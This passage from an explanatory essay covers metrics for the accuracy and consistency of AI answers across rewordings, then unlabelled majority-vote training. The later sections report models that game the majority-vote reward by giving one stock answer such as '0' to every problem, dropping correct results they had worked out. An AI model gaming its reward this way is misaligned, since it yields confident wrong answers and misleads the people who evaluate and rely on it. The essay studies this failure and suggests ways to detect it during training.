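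| The same 200 errors in both wordings | 80% | 100% | 90% | 80% |
| 100 errors in each wording, on different questions | 90% | 80% | 85% | 80% |

All-variants accuracy counts only the cases that the system gets right in every version, so it gives the constant system no undeserved credit. It also matches what the clinic cares about if patients can word the same problem in different ways. But it gives the other two systems the same 80%, although one needs someone to find and correct 200 consistent errors and the other might improve a lot with majority voting.

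*CAT* (2025) offers an adjustable version called Minimum-Consistency Accuracy. It counts a response as correct only if the model's consistency on that question reaches a chosen minimum, which a regulator could set for high-stakes uses. Suppose consistency means the share of wordings that get the most common answer. In the grid of five questions and four wordings, a minimum of 100% gives a score of 20%, the same as all-variants accuracy. A minimum of 75% gives 60%, which is above the mean accuracy of 55%, because questions 2 and 3 now count as well. According to *CAT*, a high minimum may penalise a model too heavily, while a low one resembles majority voting and can overestimate the model's accuracy.

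A buyer can also set a separate minimum for each measure, to see whether a system's problem is accuracy or consistency. The constant system and the system with 200 fixed errors would both fail a minimum accuracy of 85%, however consistent they were. The system with scattered errors would meet that minimum but fail a minimum consistency of 95%.

Two separate minimums also guarantee something about the combined score. If *p* is the share of cases right in both versions, the two accuracies add up to 2*p* plus the losses and gains. Every loss or gain is a pair with different answers, so losses and gains together can't exceed *I*. It follows that

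> *p* ≥ mean accuracy − *I* / 2

A system with at least 85% mean accuracy and 95% consistency therefore answers at least 82.5% of questions correctly in both wordings. For the clinic, the best choice seems to be separate minimums for accuracy and consistency, together with the share of questions answered correctly in every version. The clinic should also set a separate accuracy requirement for urgent messages, because a misconception about a rare symptom could barely change the overall average.

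### Training for consistency alone

Training can also lead to a constant answer if the only goal is to minimise the probability that *f*(*x*) and *f*(*T*(*x*)) differ, because a system that always answers "B" achieves the minimum of zero. TRADES guards against this with a separate term for ordinary errors, which requires labels.

Some newer methods train language models on problems without labels. The model answers a problem several times, and each answer earns a reward if it matches the most common one. In a simple version, the reward for an answer is the probability that another attempt would agree with it. Suppose a model starts with these probabilities:

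| Answer | Probability | Reward | Reward minus the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common mistake | 50% | 0.50 | +0.12 |
| The correct answer | 30% | 0.30 | −0.08 |
| Another mistake | 20% | 0.20 | −0.18 |

The average reward is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely, so it reinforces the common mistake and suppresses the correct answer. If the correct answer had started at 50%, the same process would have made the model reliably right.

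*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that majority-vote rewards drive the initially most probable answer towards a probability of 1, whether or not it is correct. Adding randomness does not generally prevent this. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) finds that a higher sampling temperature changes how fast the model settles on one answer but not whether it does. It also proves that exploration which treats all answers alike does not change the order of their probabilities. Such exploration can keep the correct answer among the model's attempts, but can't make it more probable than a wrong answer that is already ahead of it.

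*From the Inside Out* (2026) found the same pattern when it trained Qwen2.5-7B on problems from a mathematics competition, once with correct answers and once with majority votes. Agreement among the model's attempts rose much faster with majority votes, but accuracy did not benefit.

A model can also earn the same reward by giving one answer to every problem. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports this after long training with majority votes. The reward suddenly jumped while accuracy on separate test problems collapsed, and the model ended its responses with a stock answer that hardly depended on the question. *Co-rewarding* (2025) shows a model trained on majority votes giving "0" as its final answer to a problem with a different correct answer.

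*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows two responses from a small Qwen model after 846 steps of such training. In one, the model correctly calculated that a sugar solution needed 68.4 g of sugar. In the other, it derived the correct formula for the top speed of a wheel. It gave "0" as its final answer to both problems and earned the full reward because all its attempts at each problem agreed. Through training, the model had learned to discard correct answers that it could still work out.

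Majority votes can still be useful for training despite these failures. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that they can sometimes replace checked answers. Its explanation depends on whether the errors in the votes across a batch of problems have a shared component. Unrelated errors on different problems may partly cancel out, as random mistakes in labels often do. If the model answers "0" to everything, the errors all favour the same answer and are not expected to cancel. Developers can watch for such a collapse during training by counting how often each final answer appears across different problems, which needs no answer key, and by regularly checking accuracy on a small set of problems with known answers.
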